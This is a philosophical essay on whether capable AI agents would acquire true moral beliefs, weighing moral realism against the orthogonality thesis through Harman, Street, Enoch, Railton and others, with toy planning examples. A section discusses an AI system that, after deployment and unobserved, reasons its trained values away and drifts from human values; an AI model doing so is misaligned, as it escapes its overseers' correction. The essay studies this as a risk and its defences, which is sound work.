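A paperclip maker that works on the scale of a planet has to know a lot about steel, power stations and people. Step 3 of the convergence argument adds moral facts, if there are any, to that list. The online post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues briefly that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs and that moral facts are part of reality. But agents that tend to be right on average need not be right about every subject. The cook, for instance, didn't need to be right about how fast her knife went blunt.

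We can test step 3 by asking whether an agent with false moral beliefs would do worse at achieving its goals. The answer depends on what moral facts are, which philosophers dispute. Moral facts might be facts about what people think, ordinary natural facts, or facts of a separate kind that have no effects. The answer also depends on the goal, since an agent might aim to do whatever is right.

### What people judge to be right

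Suppose the paperclip maker buys steel from a supplier who refuses to deal with anyone she considers a cheat. It has to predict correctly what she will count as cheating, or it will run short of steel. Nearly every agent that deals with people needs beliefs about what they consider wrong, and a capable agent will mostly get these beliefs right.

But these are beliefs about the supplier's psychology. If she mistakenly thinks that charging interest is wicked, the agent should still predict that she will object to it. Knowing that there is nothing wrong with interest wouldn't improve the prediction. Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, makes the same point about children who set fire to a cat "because it is wrong". He argues that their belief that it is wrong explains their act, and whether the belief is true seems irrelevant.

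Some methods for training AI systems aim to learn what people value. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a program infers this from what people do. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, call these values psychological targets, because a designer can specify them without moral terms. They also point out that some people are sadists and that humanity's moral record is poor, so an accurate model of what people value could be a very inaccurate model of what is good.

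Constructivists think that moral truth depends on attitudes. On one version, the moral truths are the judgements people would reach if they reflected fully and made all their judgements consistent. Facts about psychology would then settle the moral facts, but the supplier acts on her current judgements. The agent would need to know what she would conclude after long reflection only if it planned to persuade her with good arguments. Constructivism also isn't a form of moral realism.

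An agent that manages workers or cattle has to know what hurts them, but it can manage them by knowing what they will try to avoid, even if it has no belief about whether pain is bad. Pain seems bad in itself, but this holds on either of two views of what pain is. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, considers a definition on which pain is a sensation that a creature unreflectively takes as a reason to make it stop. On that definition, the agent has to know about the creature's attitude to the sensation. If pain is instead just a sensation, which a creature might or might not mind, then a drug could make a patient enjoy it, and Street thinks few people would insist that it was still bad for him.

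### Moral facts as natural facts

Moral naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, which scientific methods can investigate. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) is the view that goodness is simply pleasure, much as water is H₂O. Nicholas Sturgeon, one of the naturalists known as Cornell realists, argues that moral facts have effects. His best-known example, included in a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), is that if Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews. If Sturgeon is right, the fact that Hitler was depraved was useful to anyone who had to predict his orders.

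Naturalism helps step 3 more than any other account of moral facts. If moral facts have effects, an error about them can make an agent's plans fail. An agent with a wide enough range of goals will then have to get many of those facts right, but only where they bear on its goals. If goodness is pleasure, and contented workers make more paperclips, the paperclip maker needs to know how contented its workers are, but not whether the fish in a distant lake are suffering.

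An agent can also know a natural fact without knowing that it is a moral one. People knew a lot about water long before anyone knew it was H₂O. Similarly, an agent might know that Hitler was ruthless, full of hatred and indifferent to suffering, and use this to predict his orders, without any belief about whether these traits are bad.

Some naturalists would deny that this is always possible. They think goodness is a natural property that no description in non-moral terms picks out. An agent that had to keep track of such a property would need a concept much like our own concept of goodness. Even then, it might use the concept only to make predictions, whereas we also use ours to guide what we do.

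Street raises a further difficulty for naturalists who are also realists. They have to say that there is a fact, independent of anyone's attitudes, about which natural property is goodness. Suppose one community uses "good" for pleasure and another uses it for the survival of the group. An agent that knows all about pleasure and group survival can deal successfully with both communities without knowing which, if either, is right.

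A naturalist could answer that if goodness is pleasure, an agent that knows all about pleasure already knows all about goodness and lacks only the word for it. That seems a fair reply, and it makes step 3 true within the limits that the agent's goals set. But it makes step 4, the claim that accurate moral beliefs would move the agent to act on them, much harder to believe, because a paperclip maker can easily believe that something is pleasant for someone else without being moved to act on that belief.

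### Moral facts without effects

Non-naturalists hold that moral facts are a third kind of fact, neither natural nor supernatural, and they usually accept that such facts cause nothing. We can work out what this implies for planning by adding a moral fact to the cook's problem.

Suppose the grinder makes children work at dangerous wheels, so that it is wrong to send him a knife and not wrong to use one. We can label each state "wrong" or "not wrong" according to what the cook did the week before. There are now four states instead of two, since the knife can be sharp or blunt under either label. The rewards and the chances of the knife going blunt are unchanged and don't depend on the label.

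The optimal policy is still to use the knife when it is sharp and send it away when it is blunt. A sharp knife is worth 16 under this policy and a blunt one 8, whichever label comes with it. Let q be the probability that the cook's model gives to the label "wrong" after she sends the knife away. In truth q is 1. But the update for a blunt knife is

0 + ½ [q × 16 + (1 − q) × 16] = 8

and q cancels out. In general, with m for the present label, the update is

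new v(s, m) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [q v(s′, wrong) + (1 − q) v(s′, not wrong)]

where q can now be different for every state, action and outcome. If v gives the same number to both labels, the part in square brackets equals that number whatever q is. So if the calculation starts from 0 everywhere, q never affects it. If the first guess favours one label, further updates shrink the difference towards zero, because no reward supports it.

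Two models that differ only in the label therefore give every policy the same value. A properly value-equivalent model can misrepresent the label, as it can any other irrelevant feature. The label is even less relevant than the colour of the knife's handle, which would matter if the cook had a policy of reacting to it. She can't react to the label, because it has no effects by which she could detect it. She can react to her own belief that something is wrong, but that belief is a natural fact about her, with natural causes such as her upbringing, so a policy of reacting to it still has the same value in both models.

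Earlier, we could work out from the cook's bets how quickly she thought her knife went blunt. We can't work out her moral beliefs by giving her more goals about knives. Suppose two cooks agree about knives, but one believes that sending a knife to this grinder is wrong and the other believes that it is fine. For any goal about sharp and blunt knives, however long and complicated, their models give each course of action the same chance of success. If both cooks only try to succeed, they have no reason to choose differently, so their success can't show which of them is right about the children. Only a goal that mentions the moral label could distinguish the two cooks.

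The cook could also do without the label and have no moral beliefs. If she has some, her success at planning is no evidence that they are true.

### The objection that natural facts settle the moral ones

A realist might object that the label can't vary in this way. Suppose a bank manager wrongfully embezzles a client's money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* uses this example to show that no second act could be exactly like the first, with the same trust, theft and consequences, except that it was right. Philosophers say that the moral supervenes on the natural, meaning there can be no moral difference without a natural one. So an agent that knows all the natural facts already knows everything that settles the moral facts.

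The cook may not have those facts, because her plans depend on what comes back from the grinder, not on who turns his wheels. But a paperclip maker that has to manage a planet may well know about the children, so suppose the agent has all the natural facts.

Supervenience implies that some rule assigns labels based on natural facts, but it doesn't specify the rule. The cook's original table has four combinations of a knife's condition and an action. A rule can call each combination wrong or not wrong, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. They all respect supervenience, since each always gives the same label to the same combination, and they all give the knife the same values, 16 and 8. The cook can discover the right entries for the rest of her table by watching what happens to knives, but she can't discover the one true rule this way, because nothing that happens to knives depends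 on which rule is true.

Weak supervenience requires a consistent rule only within each possible world, while strong supervenience requires the same rule in all of them. In the encyclopedia's example, weak supervenience would allow rightness to go with maximum happiness in one world and with virtue in another. Strong supervenience excludes this, but an agent that knows that one rule holds in every world still has to find out what the rule is.

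Harman describes two cases in which a doctor could save five people but one other person would die. In the first, the doctor can save five accident victims by letting a sixth die, and most people think she should. In the second, the doctor has five patients who each need a different organ, and could save them by cutting up a healthy man who is in hospital for tests. Most people think that would be terribly wrong. An agent could predict every medical detail of both cases, and what everyone would say about them afterwards, without having a view about why one is wrong and the other isn't, or whether most people are right.

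An agent that already predicts everything it cares about from natural facts would have no reason to work out which acts are wrong, even if it knew the true rule for doing so. Similarly, the cook could work out from her diary whether she has sent her knife away a prime number of times, and she may know how, but she has no use for the answer.

Supervenience is also a problem for non-naturalists, who have to explain why moral facts can never vary independently of natural facts if the two are so different in kind. McPherson concludes in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience* that they have few attractive ways to explain this. If that leads realists towards naturalism, step 3 becomes more plausible, with the limits already described.

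### Goals that mention moral truth

If an agent's final goal is to do whatever is right, its success depends directly on which actions are right, so a false moral belief makes it fail. Dale and Saad call this kind of goal an indirect normative target, because it refers to the right values without listing them. Designers might like such a goal because it would leave the hard moral questions to a machine that may be better at answering them.

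An agent with this goal has a reason to find out what is right, but if moral facts have no effects, it can't do so by observation or experiment. It might still succeed by reasoning. Training could also give it accurate moral beliefs, but only if the score it receives depends in some way on what is really right.

Suppose a human judge scores the agent on 100 kinds of case, and is always right about 90 of them and always wrong about the other 10. An agent that always gives the true answer agrees with the judge on 90, while one that has learned the judge's opinions, mistakes included, agrees on all 100. So training favours the agent with the less accurate moral beliefs.

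The judge doesn't have to be perfect, though. If the judge is right about every kind of case nine times out of ten, and the mistakes are random, the agent can't predict them. The best it can do is give the true answer every time, which earns it an average score of 90. Training would then produce an agent that is more reliable than its judge, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes regularly.

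Dale and Saad discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI system's actions and their preferences serve as its reward. It works well when people can judge a result more easily than they can produce it. For example, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about a thousand comparisons, in which people only had to say which of two attempts looked more like a backflip. On difficult moral questions, however, experts disagree, and Dale and Saad doubt that anyone could assemble a large, uncontroversial set of answers.

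During training, an agent that wants to do what is right may behave exactly like one that wants to do what its judges call right. Even if training produced the first kind of agent, that would not support the convergence claim, which is supposed to hold for capable agents in general, including those that want to make paperclips.

### Harman's argument from explanation

Two well-known arguments against moral realism resemble the label example. Both start from a premise about where moral beliefs come from, and philosophers have replied to both in detail.

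| | Argument from explanation (Harman) | Evolutionary argument (Street) | Label example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What accounts for the beliefs | the observer's moral sensibility | natural selection, to a large extent | whatever the agent started with or picked up |
| What moral truth adds to that account | apparently nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Conclusion | observation doesn't support basic moral principles | if moral truths are independent of our attitudes, most of our moral beliefs are probably false | an agent can plan perfectly with any moral beliefs or none |

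Harman compares the burning cat with an experiment in physics. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." To explain why he thinks this, we can reasonably assume that a proton really caused the trail. If his training alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would not be evidence of a proton. To explain why you think it is wrong when you see children set fire to a cat, we have to assume that there are children and a burning cat, and that you have a certain moral sensibility. We don't seem to need the further assumption that it really is wrong.

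A moral principle might explain why burning the cat is wrong, but that is different from explaining why you think so. Harman's argument is about the act of observing, which lecture notes from Harvard University (2022) distinguish from what someone observes.

He also considers whether ethics might be like mathematics, since numbers have no effect on our senses either. But physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so observation supports it indirectly. Planning agents need mathematics for much the same reason. Nobody seems to need a purely moral assumption to explain an observation or build a bridge.

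A fact can explain what an agent observes without affecting how well the agent does, and the reverse is also possible. The red handle of the cook's knife explains why she sees red but makes no difference to her plans. Next week's weather may ruin her plans, though it can't explain anything she sees today. Moral facts without effects neither explain what an agent observes nor affect how well it does, so Harman's argument and the label example lead to similar conclusions about them.

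Sturgeon replied that moral facts do explain things, and proposed a test. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining some fact, that fact would have been the same even if the assumption had been false. Hitler would not have given the same orders if he had not been depraved. In the case of the cat, supervenience helps Sturgeon, because the children's act would have to differ in some natural respect for it not to be wrong. If they had been pouring water over the cat instead of petrol, for example, you would not have thought that the act was wrong.

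However, many useless properties pass this check. One is the property of being either the burning of a cat or the wearing of a hat. If the children's act had not had this property, they would not have been burning the cat, and you would not have judged them as you did. But nobody needs the property to explain your judgement. For planning, a label matters only if it improves an agent's predictions once the agent has the natural facts. If those facts settle whether the label applies, it can't improve the predictions of an agent that has all of them and can work out what follows.

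Sturgeon's position is stronger for agents that don't have all the facts. "Depraved" summarises a lot about a person, and someone who knew only that Hitler was depraved could predict many of his acts. So an agent with limited memory may well find such summaries useful. But their usefulness depends on how well they help the agent predict, and an agent that thought depravity admirable would predict equally well.

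Harman doesn't treat the argument as proof that there are no moral facts. The argument assumes that we can have evidence for a kind of hypothesis only if such hypotheses sometimes explain what we observe, and he thinks this assumption is too strong. Claims about the average American never explain what we observe about any particular American, but we can have evidence for them because they summarise facts about individuals. If moral facts were similarly made up of natural facts, we could have evidence for them too.

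### Street's argument from evolution

Street first claims that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. In nearly every culture, people think they have reason to survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay those who help them. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants. Other primates seem to have simpler versions of these tendencies. Chimpanzees, for example, are inclined to help others that have groomed them or shared food. Street grants that culture and reflection have also shaped our values, and that her argument depends on this evolutionary account being roughly right.

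A realist then has to explain how natural selection relates to the moral truth. If there is no relation, selection has pushed our values in directions that have nothing to do with what is true. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. You might arrive, but only by an extraordinary coincidence. Reflection doesn't solve the problem, because we can only test our values against our other values, and selection has influenced all of them.

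The realist can instead say that selection favoured people who recognised moral truths because recognising them was useful. Street replies that not every truth is useful to a creature. Most animals would gain nothing from detecting the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves, and the organs for it would use energy. Detecting a fire or a predator is obviously useful. But if moral truths are non-natural, a creature can't "run into such truths or fall over them or be eaten by them". The cook can ignore the label for nearly the same reason.

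Street prefers what she calls the adaptive link account. Believing that you should care for your children makes you care for them, and so you leave more descendants, whether or not the belief is true. The belief works rather like the reflex that pulls your hand away from a hot surface. This account is simpler than the realist's because it doesn't rely on moral truth. It also explains things that the realist's account doesn't, such as why people readily favour their own group over outsiders, a tendency many now think is mistaken.

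The same effect appears in the cook if her moral beliefs influence what she does. If she thinks it wrong to send the knife away, she never has it sharpened, so a blunt knife is worth 2 to her. If she thinks she has a duty to send it, a blunt knife is worth 8. Training for reward would favour the second belief, although in this example the first is true. So steps 3 and 4 can work against each other. Training gives true moral beliefs no advantage if an agent's moral beliefs don't affect what it does, and if they do, training favours whichever beliefs lead to the rewarded behaviour.

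Street rejects realism rather than conclude that nearly all our moral beliefs are wrong. If moral truths depend on our attitudes, that dependence explains why our attitudes match them. This view would let us keep our moral beliefs, but it would not support the convergence claim, because agents with very different attitudes might have different moral truths to discover.

The best-known realist reply is David Enoch's *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010). Enoch thinks the hardest thing for a realist to explain is why our moral beliefs match the moral truths if neither causes the other. Lutz, in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, traces this problem back to a similar one in mathematics. Hartry Field compared the mathematical problem to explaining how someone's beliefs about a remote village in Nepal could be nearly all true when nothing connects him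 with the village.

Enoch proposes that a third factor explains why our moral beliefs match the moral truths. Natural selection favours beliefs that help us survive, such as the belief that we should look after our children. If survival is at least somewhat good, these beliefs will tend to be true. The match is then no coincidence, even though the moral truths didn't cause the beliefs.

Critics object that Enoch assumes a moral truth, that survival is good, to explain how we know moral truths. Lutz describes a stalemate in which some realists look for an explanation that avoids assuming a moral truth and others think there is nothing wrong with assuming one.

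Whether or not the reply works for people, it doesn't carry over to an agent trained to make paperclips. Training favours beliefs that lead to more paperclips, so an account like Enoch's would need the assumption that paperclips are good. They aren't, at least in the numbers such an agent would make, so any beliefs about value that training gave the agent would match the truth only by luck. The third factor would work for a trained agent if its reward happened to coincide with something good, but the match would then be due to whoever chose the reward.

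Dogramaci (2022) disputes a different part of Street's argument, the contrast between moral beliefs and perception. He argues that evolution can explain why our moral beliefs are reliable just as well as it explains why our senses are. Part of his case comes from metasemantics, the study of how words and thoughts get their meanings. If what a creature means by "wrong" depends partly on how it uses the word, it can't easily be mistaken about everything it calls wrong. But an agent with very different aims might then mean something else by its word, as the two communities did with "good", so its beliefs could be true without being about what we call wrong.

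### How training differs from natural selection

Natural selection has only ever favoured reproduction, but designers can reward an agent directly for its moral judgements and test it on cases that would hardly ever arise in practice. Training can also change individual judgements, whereas people, as Street points out, probably inherit only simpler tendencies, such as an urge to protect their young, which influence their moral judgements indirectly.

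Another difference is that some agents keep their world model separate from their goal, as a planning agent does when its designers specify the reward. Human values drive action, so selection has acted on them for as long as they have existed. If a paperclip maker has moral beliefs, they may sit in its world model without influencing what it does. Training for paperclips then doesn't push them in any direction, and they stay where they started, like the boat in Street's comparison if there were no wind. Training similarly left harmless errors uncorrected in Grimm and colleagues' models.

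Training could give an agent more accurate moral beliefs than evolution gave us, but only if the people who score it are reliable, and evolution shaped their values too. Dale and Saad consider the worst case, in which our values are so badly and permanently mistaken that we can't guess at the right ones. To avoid this problem, designers could tell an AI system to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, but their decision to do so would rest on a moral judgement that is open to the same doubt.

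Dale and Saad find such sweeping arguments less plausible than narrower ones. For example, we may favour our own group or species only because doing so helped our ancestors. If so, human judges are likely to make the same mistake repeatedly about outsiders and animals, and training would teach that mistake to the agent.

### What an agent might do with such arguments

A capable AI system may come across these arguments and apply them to its own values. Dale and Saad illustrate the arguments with a thought experiment based on one by the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you find out that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You no longer have any good reason to hold the belief, though it might still be true by coincidence.

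An AI system would know that people had shaped its values, and that people often influence one another in ways that have little to do with truth. It might conclude that its values were like the belief about baobabs that came from the pill. It could then give them up, but it would not have learned what the true values were, just as finding out about the pill doesn't tell you where baobabs grow. So an agent that reasons well about where its values came from could move away from ours without getting closer to the moral truth.

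This could happen after training has apparently succeeded. If a system first encounters such an argument after it is in use, its values may change when nobody is checking them. Dale and Saad doubt that designers could prevent this by keeping the arguments from it, since a capable system with internet access would find them or work them out. Training it to accept some of the arguments and reject others is also risky, because a system that learned to give up prejudice against other species might go on to give up the special importance of friends and family.

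Dale and Saad recommend that designers make AI systems too slow to change their values rather than too quick, because responding wrongly to an argument for changing its values could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while responding correctly won't make a dangerous system safe. They also propose a parliament of several AI systems with different moral views, which can act only if most or all of them agree. They hope that an argument that misleads one member won't mislead the others. In a simple test, the members might be a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties, and a follower of common sense. All three would read an argument that the badness of early death is an evolutionary illusion, then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. The proposal relies on inaction being safer than a mistaken action, which Dale and Saad admit is not true in combat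 or on a motorway.

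## Whether accurate moral beliefs could arrive as a by-product of general learning

An agent can learn things it has no use for. The cook learned to count to keep track of her knives, but the same skill lets her look for prime numbers in her diary. If a capable agent picked up moral truths in this way, step 3 of the convergence argument could be true even though no goal about knives or paperclips requires knowing those truths.

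Whether general learning could give an agent accurate moral beliefs depends on what the agent learns for other reasons and whether any of it leads to moral truths. The agent might learn to deal with other agents, question its own goals, or reason in general. Many AI systems also learn to predict human writing, which includes a great deal about right and wrong.

### Learning to deal with others

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, concludes from children's early development that they learn ethics largely for themselves, with the same general abilities they use to learn about objects, language and other minds. By nine months, infants can tell from people's behaviour what they are trying to do. In their second year they will help a stranger finish a task without encouragement or reward. At three or four they resist an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair,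 and give that as their reason. Brain imaging is so far mostly consistent with Railton's conclusion, because moral judgement relies on a network of regions that people also use to remember, imagine the future and work out what others are thinking.

To predict other people well, a child has to represent what they want and believe, even when she wants and believes something different. Ethical judgement requires the same ability. She also has to trust people before she has evidence that they are reliable, since otherwise she would never get it. Railton suggests that a readiness to cooperate is therefore part of how people learn. If general and ethical abilities have a common source, it would be hard to remove the ethical ones from a highly intelligent system without damaging the rest.

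Railton's evidence for this includes psychopaths, who tend to have trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. But two abilities can fail together because they share a cause, even if neither depends on the other. Railton also grants that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but he replies that they exploit a community they could not have built, because a group of such people would never share enough knowledge. Self-driving cars would similarly learn faster if they pooled their data.

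This is a good argument that agents who need one another should cooperate, but it makes cooperation depend on the need. Suppose two agents trade steel. Each gains 3 from every honest deal. If one cheats, it gains 5 from that deal, but the other becomes so cautious that the cheat gains only 1 from each later deal. Let q be the probability, after each deal, that there will be another. The expected totals are

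honest: 3 / (1 − q)

cheating: 5 + q / (1 − q)

If q, the chance that two agents meet again after each encounter, is 0.9, honesty brings 30 and cheating 14. If q is 0.2, honesty brings 3.75 and cheating 5.25. Honesty brings more whenever q is above ½. An agent that can't estimate q may do best to be honest with everyone, but one that can estimate it will be honest only with those it expects to meet again. So a more capable agent can have reason to treat fewer others well.

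Railton thinks that even a superintelligent machine should see that humans are worth more as partners than "as peons or fodder". That may be true while humans can contribute something the machine lacks. If it stops being true, an agent that cooperated for the benefits has no reason to continue.

Railton writes that a system could do something like empathising if it could model what others feel and want, and if it gave their goals weight of their own in its decisions. General learning will produce the first ability in any agent that has to predict people. The second concerns the agent's goals and need not come with the first, since a torturer can model pain very well without giving it any weight.

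His polls of students at the University of Michigan illustrate the difference between what is useful to know about people and what is right. In each case below, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless the student does something that kills one other person.

| Case | What the student would do | Share who say one should do it | Most common effect on trust in a roommate who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
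| Switch | divert the trolley towards one worker | about 80% | no change |
| Wave | wave the five off the track, which leads another man onto it | 70–90% | no change |
| Footbridge | push a large man in front of the trolley | about 25% | lower |
| Beckon | beckon a large man onto the track | 30–40% | lower |

Railton stresses that these were classroom polls, not controlled experiments. He suggests that students judge an act partly by imagining what kind of person would do it. This would explain why most object to beckoning, even though it involves no physical force. It also fits his view that moral intuitions come from a general model of people, since knowing whom to trust is useful to almost anyone.

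But the right act may not be the one that earns trust. About a quarter of the students think one should push the man, while only about 5 per cent would trust a roommate more for having done so. If those who favour pushing are right, a model that predicts trustworthiness perfectly will still mislead an agent that uses it to decide which acts are right. Even if they are wrong, it isn't because the model is useful for choosing friends.

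### Reflecting on goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think a different general ability would lead an agent to ethics. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds good means to a given goal, from general intelligence, which can also step back and ask what matters. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence. But a chess program that knows only the board is harmless, and to become dangerous it would have to notice electricity supplies, its opponents' psychology and its own off switch. They argue that an agent able to consider all this could also question its goal.

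They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult who plays chess with a young child may let the child win so that both enjoy the game. But the general already wanted to win the war and the adult already cared about the child, so neither example shows that a wider view would make an agent care about something new.

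Müller and Cannon also list thoughts that defenders of orthogonality must suppose their superintelligent Go player would lack. Some of these would help it win, such as the thought that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A might pay for a series of trades that left it with what it had at the start. Another thought on the list is that stabbing people hurts them and should be avoided. The player may need to know that stabbing hurts people in order to predict how they will react. But it has no use for the thought that stabbing should be avoided, or that some things are more important than winning at Go, because neither bears on winning.

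An agent with general abilities may still have thoughts beyond that line, but as Häggström replied, it need not conclude that they are true. Müller and Cannon mention Bentham, Aristotle and Kant as philosophers who reasoned from facts about people to an ethical principle. All three could reflect on goals, yet they arrived at different principles. Müller and Cannon add that some arguments support the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it themselves. So reflection alone doesn't guarantee agreement or safety.

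Humans sometimes change their goals after reflection, so one might expect an intelligent machine to do the same. Dung first replies that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This seems doubtful, since hunger strikers put a cause before food. His second, better reply is that in many AI systems, a process separate from the system's reasoning determines its goal, whereas in humans the two may be connected. But this reply is weaker for systems that first learn by imitating human writing, because they may also learn our habit of questioning goals.

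### The comparison with mathematics

Natural selection favoured the ability to reason, which mathematicians eventually used to prove Fermat's last theorem, although it never favoured knowledge of the theorem itself. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, defend moral knowledge against Street's evolutionary argument by claiming that reason can reach some moral truths too. Davies (2015), an unpublished draft, sets out their reasoning, whose two premises come from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick.

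1. From the point of view of the universe, no one's good matters more than anyone else's.
2. A rational being should aim at what is good in general, and not just at a part of it.
3. So each of us should give other people's good the same weight as our own.

Evolution can't easily explain belief in the conclusion, because anyone who acted on it would treat their own children like strangers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer infer that people believe it because reason shows it to be true. Street had already considered the idea that moral knowledge is a by-product of some other ability, and she thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if an ability that evolved for other purposes happened to find moral truths. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that a general ability to reason is more likely to evolve than one that reaches only useful conclusions, so we should expect it to produce some useless truths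 and even some harmful ones.

If this argument works, it should also work for machines. Training an agent to make paperclips could give it a general ability to reason, and that ability could lead it to conclude that everyone's good matters equally.

Davies accepts that reason can take us from the premises to the conclusion, but objects that de Lazari-Radek and Singer don't derive the premises from anything. They think we simply see that the premises are true. The first premise is also ambiguous. Perhaps everyone's good matters equally from the point of view of the universe because no one's matters at all. A paperclip maker could agree with that and keep making paperclips. Davies also reports Guy Kahane's related point that, even if the argument is valid, it shows only that if something is good for people, we should be impartial about who gets it, and doesn't show that anything is good.

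De Lazari-Radek and Singer use an imaginary case by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. In Street's version, his dentist offers him an operation on Tuesday without anaesthetic or one on Wednesday with it. He chooses Tuesday if Wednesday is even slightly inconvenient. When Tuesday comes, he is terrified and probably tries to change the appointment. If this man is irrational, his future pain seems to give him a reason to avoid it even though he doesn't care about it now, which would mean that not all our reasons depend on our desires.

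Davies replies that this assumes the kind of realism Street's argument attacks. The case is also a poor guide to paperclip makers. The man makes plans he will later want to undo, so he does badly by his own standards. A paperclip maker that ignores everyone's pain every day of the week need never regret a plan. One can still think it is making a mistake, but not an inconsistency it could discover by checking its plans against one another.

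In *Evolution and impartiality*, Kahane (2014) argues that de Lazari-Radek and Singer's appeal to evolution defeats itself. They use evolution to discredit the belief that we should favour ourselves and our families, but it explains equally well why we think suffering is bad. If evolutionary explanations discredit beliefs, they discredit that one too, and any defence of it may also work for partiality. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) revisits their argument and takes a more sceptical position, partly because equally careful thinkers disagree.

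### Good reasoning from different starting points

Parfit held that moral facts cause nothing but that we can still respond to the credibility of certain moral beliefs. He compared a sceptic to a despot who demands that we show a clock is right without assuming anything about the correct time. We can't do it, but that doesn't mean the clock is wrong. Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, agrees with this but is puzzled by Parfit's further claim that evolution did not produce most of our moral beliefs, because if evolution didn't cause them, some other natural process did, and the moral facts played no part in that process either.

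Chappell thinks realists should instead deny that the cause of a moral belief discredits it. In his view, some psychologies are fitting, meaning that they respond to reasons as the moral facts require. An agent with a fitting psychology can know moral truths even if it can't prove to a sceptic that its psychology is fitting. Street compares such confidence to insisting that one has won the lottery. Chappell answers that we give lottery tickets equal odds because we know how the draw works. Moral truths aren't settled by a random draw, so we needn't treat every moral view as equally likely.

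This may well protect human moral knowledge, but it counts against the claim that capable agents converge on the moral truth. Chappell accepts that there could be aliens who sincerely believe pain is good, and that their view could be consistent but wrong. To judge whether an alien species is morally reliable, he would look at whether its members are sympathetic or enjoy torture, not at how clever they are. An agent with the wrong starting points could therefore reason very well and still end up with false moral beliefs.

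Mathematicians have starting points too, but we still expect a capable agent to get mathematics right. One reason is that mathematical mistakes interfere with almost any goal. A paperclip maker that thinks 12 boxes of 12 contain 140 paperclips will misjudge how many boxes it needs. Engineering, prediction and planning all depend on arithmetic, and most of them also depend on more advanced mathematics. These tasks don't require Fermat's last theorem, but they test the rules of reasoning used to prove it. An agent could follow rules that work for every calculation it will ever need and fail elsewhere, but such rules would usually be more complicated than the correct ones. An agent that learns general rules is therefore likely to learn correct ones.

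We can test moral reasoning in the same way by asking what its uses would teach an agent. Compare two rules:

- Give weight to everyone's interests.
- Give weight to the interests of those who can help or harm you.

In the steel trade, both rules lead to honest dealing with a regular partner. They differ on how to treat strangers, animals and people with no power, and in those cases the second rule serves most goals better. It isn't much more complicated than the first, and people have often lived by it. So an agent that generalised from its successes could easily settle on the second rule, even if the first is true.

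Another advantage of mathematics is that mathematicians can check a proof with a high degree of certainty, as the online essay *Morality Isn't Logical* points out. If the system they use is consistent, no one will later prove the opposite. Moral arguments have no such guarantee, and people regularly draw opposite conclusions from the same premise. From the premise that distance doesn't matter, one person may argue that we ought to help distant strangers as much as our neighbours, and another may conclude that we owe neither of them much.

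The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, and no practical use seems to settle it. Mathematicians who disagree about it are in a slightly similar position to moral philosophers. The by-product argument is strong for the parts of mathematics that follow from rules with many uses, but much weaker for questions that depend on which extra axioms we adopt.

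Some moral knowledge follows from general reasoning. For example, if suffering is bad whoever suffers, and fish suffer, then the suffering of fish is bad. A capable agent will be good at drawing such conclusions and at finding contradictions between someone's principles and their judgements about cases. It could work out what our principles imply more accurately than any philosopher. But an agent can know everything that follows from moral premises without believing the premises.

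Parfit was more hopeful. He wrote at the end of *Reasons and Persons* that non-religious ethics was at an early stage and might one day reach agreement as mathematics does. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* quotes his conclusion that "it is not irrational to have high hopes". He may be right about humans, who have similar bodies, upbringings and emotions, but agreement among them would be weaker evidence about agents that start from something else.

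### What predicting text teaches

Railton noticed that language systems had learned grammar by predicting text, without anyone programming it in. He asked whether similar methods might let a machine discover what matters ethically in human interactions, and in Railton (2022), *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics*, he asked how far such learning could go. The question now has practical importance because most of the capable agents of 2026 began as language models, trained to predict the next piece of a text, and were only later trained by reinforcement learning.

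Their first objective is therefore a form of maximum likelihood, not value equivalence. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next word (or part of a word) a probability, and its loss is

−ln p(the word that comes next)

Learning a fact can reduce a language model's prediction loss if the fact helps to predict what people write, even if it has no effect on any reward. Training therefore favours learning about the colour of knife handles, medieval tax law and the opinions of moral philosophers.

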